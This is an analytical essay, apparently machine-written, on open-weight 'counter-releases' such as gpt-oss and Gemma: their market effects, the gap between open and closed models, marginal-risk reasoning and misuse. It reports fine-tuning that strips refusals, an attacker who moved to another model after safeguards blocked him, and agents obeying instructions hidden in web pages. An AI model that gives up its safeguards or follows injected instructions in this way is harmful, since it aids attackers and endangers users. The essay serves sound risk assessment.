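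The Chinese government's talks with companies about restricting overseas access also covered unreleased models, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*. If some of those models never appear, it would be a mistake to credit gpt-oss for their absence.

Meta closed its best model after gpt-oss came out. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the April 2026 launch a clean break with Llama, which had met a middling reaction. But Llama had already declined on OpenRouter before gpt-oss, and its last major release, Llama 4, came out four months before OpenAI's models. Meta already had reason to change course, and it returned to open weights in August 2026. OpenAI's release may have made Meta less willing to publish another mediocre Llama, but these events can be explained without it.

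American companies also kept building on Chinese models. According to Hugging Face's summer report, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model of that size. AMD wants popular models to run well on its chips, and in 2026 the popular very large ones were mostly Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had shown that a strong American model could lead its size class, but OpenAI had no larger open model for AMD to convert.

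### From free models to paid ones

In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, conducted with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones, so about 63% of open-model users also used a closed model.

This overlap could come from free users upgrading or from paying customers moving their simpler work to free models. The survey does not follow people over time. It also groups all open models together, so a developer who uses Qwen and Claude counts the same as one who started with gpt-oss and then bought access to GPT-5.

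Mozilla found a better sign of possible upgrades in the difficulties developers reported. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one. Those who gave up on open models were more likely than those who stayed to mention operational problems, while cost and legal compliance made little difference. A developer who likes gpt-oss but struggles to keep it running could pay OpenAI to do that work, but could also pay a hosting company to run gpt-oss or pay Anthropic instead.

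There is more direct evidence of users moving the other way. In June 2026 the bank UBS reported that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. One common method is to send each task to the cheapest model that can do it and keep the most expensive one for difficult reasoning, important code and long documents. The same article reports that open models handled almost a third of AI requests on the web platform Vercel that month. The startup Lindy went further and reportedly switched from Claude to DeepSeek. It is only one company, but counter-releases are supposed to prevent this kind of loss.

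These moves took a great deal of low-priced work from the leaders but reduced their revenue less than the token counts suggest. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that open models earned only about 15% of the money spent through OpenRouter, while their share of tokens was about three times as high. If that share was 45%, customers paid about 4.6 times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

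OpenAI may not know how many gpt-oss users become paying customers, because it cannot see who runs the weights. It could ask new customers which models they had used before, but it would still have to work out how many of the former gpt-oss users would have bought access to GPT-5 anyway.

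## How far counter-releases spread capability

A few of the people who run gpt-oss or Gemma may want to do harm. How much difference these models made depends on what people could already download, which was a lot by August 2025.

### Ceiling, reach and know-how

A release can spread capability in three ways:

- It can raise the ceiling, meaning the ability of the best model anyone can download.
- It can widen reach by making an existing level of ability run on cheaper hardware, or by offering it under freer terms.
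- It can spread know-how that helps other developers build their own models.

A release can raise the ceiling on what open models can do, widen reach, or spread know-how without doing the other two. Kimi K3.1 Pro raised the ceiling in November 2026, but few people own machines that can hold its 2.8 trillion parameters. A laptop model that can do what needed a server a year ago widens reach without raising the ceiling. A paper about a better training method spreads know-how even without weights.

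OpenAI's gpt-oss does not seem to have been more capable than the best open-weight models already available. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below two Chinese models that people could already download, DeepSeek's updated R1 (142.2) and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (145.8). The margins of error overlap, so gpt-oss-120b may have been as good as either, but it was not clearly better.

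The gpt-oss release did more to widen access, because its models need less hardware. At the same 4.25 bits per weight, Qwen3 235B would take up about 125 gigabytes and need two 80-gigabyte chips, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop. The licence added little, because Epoch also classes R1 and Qwen3 as unrestricted.

Gemma's effect has been almost entirely to let more people run capable models. Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, scores 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, six points more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model almost eight times as large released eleven months earlier. It is two points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and six below the original from that March. As far as benchmarks can show, people could run something not far from GPT-4 on a home graphics card about a year after OpenAI launched it. Epoch's *Open-weight models* includes a more general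 finding, from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. Other companies also published small models, so without Gemma the same thing would probably have happened slightly later. Google also made Gemma legally easier to use by moving Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0.

Google has also shared more know-how than OpenAI. It published Gemma's base models and explained how it distilled them, while OpenAI withheld gpt-oss's base model and described its training only in outline. Chinese developers had no great shortcut to learn from gpt-oss, because they were already getting similar results from similar amounts of computing. Epoch estimates that training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for gpt-oss-120b, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3 235B and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1. The most useful part of gpt-oss for them was probably its full reasoning, which anyone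 can collect and use to train another model, though R1 had offered the same since January.

### Measuring the open-closed gap

The open-closed gap measures how many months the best open model lags behind the best closed model in capability. Epoch calculates this lag for each day in a period and averages the results. For each day, it takes the open model with the highest ECI score and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better.

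Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. On this rule, the gap from January 1 to May 28, 2026, averaged four months and eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months.

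Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. It came out on April 20, 2026, with 151.6 points, more than GPT-5's 150.0 but less than the 153.5 Gemini 3 Pro had scored on November 18, 2025. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it appeared. The gap then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Epoch had found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had grown only slightly, if at all. Epoch thinks its figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

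Other tests and rules give different estimates of the gap. Using Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. That estimate is for the model's release day, when the gap is smallest. The forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reached a more pessimistic conclusion using WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. No open model had caught up with o1 on those tasks eleven months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

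Testers have separately measured hacking ability, which matters most for misuse. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps, and AISI said it could not predict how soon open models would match them.

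Epoch's newest estimate, from October 16, 2026, puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The leading open model in that analysis was GLM-5.3.

| Source | Period or date | What the tests covered | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
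| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is higher than any of these. The table suggests that open models have stayed several months behind and are not about to catch up. It does not show that the gap doubled during 2026, because the differences between estimates come largely from the choice of tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will fall short in at least some areas.

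No counter-release appears to have narrowed the gap. Epoch's calculation uses only the best open model on each day, so the average would have been the same without gpt-oss-120b. Epoch gives no score for Gemma 4 31B, but at launch Google claimed only third place for it among open models in users' votes. Since mid-2025, the open models that set new highs in capability have come from Chinese developers.

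OpenAI or Google could narrow the gap between their open-weight models and Kimi at any time. A counter-release only has to be weaker than the company's own best model, which is several months ahead of Kimi. So far neither company has released an open-weight model that falls between the two.

The gap also doesn't reflect differences in price. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can make do with a model from several months ago can try many more targets for the same money.

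### What a release adds to the danger

People who defend an open release often argue from its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If thousands of people already have a stronger open model, someone planning an attack will use that model, and releasing a weaker one adds little danger. This argument applies well to counter-releases because they follow open models that rivals have already released.

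The argument that a counter-release adds little capability holds only if the comparison is with models that people can already download. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten safeguards. A downloadable model of equal capability therefore gives attackers a way to avoid those controls.

Marginal risk also depends on how many people can run a model. Suppose 1,000 people want to write malicious software. An existing open model is good enough to help them, but only 20 can get the servers to run it privately. A new model is exactly as good and runs on a laptop, which 500 of them own. Judged by test scores alone, the new model adds no risk, although 25 times as many people now have private help. Some of them could already have rented the older model from a hosting company, but a hosting company can keep records and refuse customers. Since gpt-oss and Gemma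 have mostly increased the number of people who can run capable models, this is the kind of risk they are most likely to add.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b after removing its refusals and training it further in biology or hacking, as a determined attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

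Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model would come near the threshold OpenAI calls High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already found that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b was below High in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of the worst-case tests because the model was not close to the threshold and extra training was unlikely to change that.

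OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek's updated R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High capability level. For biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent the most a user could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it.

The table shows how the modified gpt-oss did on the four main biology tests:

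| Test | Human experts' score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how, multiple choice) | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | About 20% | Worse | No measurable difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems with unpublished procedures) | Set by 12 specialists | Worse | Clearly better |

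The modified gpt-oss did better than the experts on the long written answers but worse at finding what had gone wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1 with a web browser.

Further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Wallace and colleagues tested it on competition puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, and on five simulated networks. On the professional-level puzzles, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every test. Without hints, no model succeeded on any of the simulated networks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to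 solve three-quarters of them. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with its tools and giving up too soon, rather than from the hacking itself.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of new capability in biology but would not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

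OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training that it did not give the rival open models. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less to what open models could already do. When Wallace and colleagues tested the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, they found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares models only by their test scores, though it acknowledges that models can also differ in how easy they are to run or modify. This is a large omission, because gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip. The paper also notes that its training data was fairly small, its tools were simple, and most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A patient attacker might get more out of the model than the researchers did.

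### What the outside reviewers could ask for

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of them.

In its review, METR could recommend only additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and only for catastrophic risks. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days, with data it could obtain. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model would be better evidence than any written exam, but it would be hard to organise in that time.

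METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold because of its results on the other three. Scoring slightly below o3 is therefore less reassuring, since o3 may itself have been only just acceptable, and much of the evidence that such a model is still below the threshold comes from one test.

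OpenAI commissioned the review, chose its scope and decided which recommendations to follow. But the company tested a modified version of its model, which is what attackers would use. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the unmodified version refused unsafe requests.

The study has influenced later discussion of open models. A framework by Tse and colleagues, partly the work of the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites it, as does *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Knowledge of how to test models can spread as well as capability, though a citation does not mean that Z.AI runs the same tests.

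### Ten small steps

Every release can pass a marginal-risk test while the total danger keeps rising. Suppose the best open model has 100 points on some scale of dangerous ability, and companies may publish anything up to 5% above the best model already available. They publish ten models, each 3% above the last:

100 × 1.03¹⁰ = 134.4

All ten releases pass, and the last is 34% above the start. If serious danger begins at 130, the ninth release is already past that point, at 130.5, and still passes. If the companies had measured every model against the original 100, the second release would have failed, at 106.1.

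Wallace and colleagues wrote that companies should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any single large jump.

Real open models have climbed in a similar way. These are six Chinese models with their scores on Epoch's general index:

| Open model | Release | ECI score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
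| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps with the previous model's, so each developer could have said that its model was about as capable as one already available. But the ranges of the first and last models do not overlap. The index measures general ability, and dangerous abilities need not rise with it. Tests of dangerous abilities are also noisy, however. Some of the error margins in OpenAI's study were several percentage points wide, and a company using such a test will often fail to detect a 3% increase.

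gpt-oss-120b was not a step in this climb, because it scored below all six. A successor might have to be, because it would need to beat Kimi to win users back. If rivals answered with slightly better models, a marginal-risk test would approve every move.

Models have already become much better at attacking simulated networks. In August 2025, no open or closed model in OpenAI's study got through even an easy one without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 once completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two tests used different networks, but the later one was hardly easier.

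### Which models attackers use

Attackers use open models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to free hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let a language model use hacking tools and plan an attack by itself.

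Martin's account names six of these frameworks but no AI model, so the phrase "open models" could refer to GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi or gpt-oss. The account also mentions illegal resellers, which sell access to closed models, so keeping weights private does not keep every attacker out.

Even investigators may find it hard to tell which model an attacker used, because the most prominent framework, Artex, works with any large language model (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). In some cases, attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Artex also shows that withdrawing something after publishing it does little good. Its developer removed the official copy after people misused it, but the FBI found that other copies and a commercial version kept spreading.

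A few reports do name models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen users of Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. At the time, in June, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking, by CAISI's assessment. Forkast describes an attacker who tried Claude Code, Qwen and GLM, and settled on DeepSeek because the safety controls on American services had blocked the attempts. This attacker used DeepSeek through its paid interface, so did not need the published weights.

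In October 2026 Epoch reported that researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so the attacks would have worked on ordinary people's computers.

The open models that these reports connect with hacking come from Chinese developers, not from OpenAI or Google. This is to be expected if attackers choose the most capable model that will carry out their requests. The pattern does not show that gpt-oss and Gemma are harmless. A person who runs gpt-oss at home leaves no record for anyone to find, and a fraudster who needs thousands of convincing emails doesn't need the open model that is best at hacking.

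### Fixed limits

A company can avoid the problem of small steps by setting a fixed limit on dangerous ability and not publishing any model above it, whatever others have published. OpenAI's High threshold can serve as such a limit.

Such a limit could soon rule out useful models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. In July 2025, weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A good successor to gpt-oss, trained with the methods behind OpenAI's newer models, might exceed the limit. This may be partly why OpenAI has not published one, though the commercial reasons would be enough on their own.

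A fixed limit also restrains only the companies that adopt it. In the example, if one company stops at 129 and another publishes a model at 134, anyone can download the second model. The first company has still avoided making that ability cheaper to run or easier to copy. Whether that benefit justifies leaving open releases to less careful developers depends mostly on whether they would follow its example, and nothing in the releases of 2026 suggests that they would.

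### Time to prepare

Another response is to accept that dangerous abilities will spread and use the delay to prepare. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models for several months before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. On this view, the leading companies should avoid publishing anything that shortens the gap, and gpt-oss and Gemma do no harm as long as they are no more capable than the best open models already available.

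The NCSC said that organisations could prevent nearly everything it had seen by following standard security practice, and that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. AI also helps with repairs. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said developers were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system that most servers use, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month.

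The Firefox result shows the limits of this, because attackers can learn where a flaw is from its public fix and can now use a cheap model to exploit it before users get the update. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right, since Hugging Face, unlike a typical hospital, has many engineers who know how to use such a model.

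Preparation is harder in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best. So the same delay of several months gives much less protection against a biological threat than against a hacker.

### Safer defaults and displacement

Most people use a model with little or no modification, so careful default behaviour protects them even if an expert could remove it. If gpt-oss declines a dangerous request, that will stop a curious teenager and perhaps an impulsive adult.

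Refusal training will not stop a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data did not help much either. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and the two models scored about the same on biology tests once neither would refuse. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent Chinese open models.

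A stronger case for counter-releases is that a leader's tested model can displace models built with less care. This would reduce accidents and attacks on the users themselves. For example, if 1,000 companies each run an AI agent on a model that follows 12% of the malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, and each agent encounters one such instruction, there would be 120 incidents. If half of the companies switched to a model that follows 1%, there would be 65. The twelvefold ratio comes from what CAISI found for a DeepSeek model in 2025, and the difference is probably smaller for newer Chinese models.

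The benefit of a counter-release depends on who switches to it. Even if every legitimate business had given up DeepSeek for gpt-oss, the attacker in Forkast's report could still have chosen DeepSeek.
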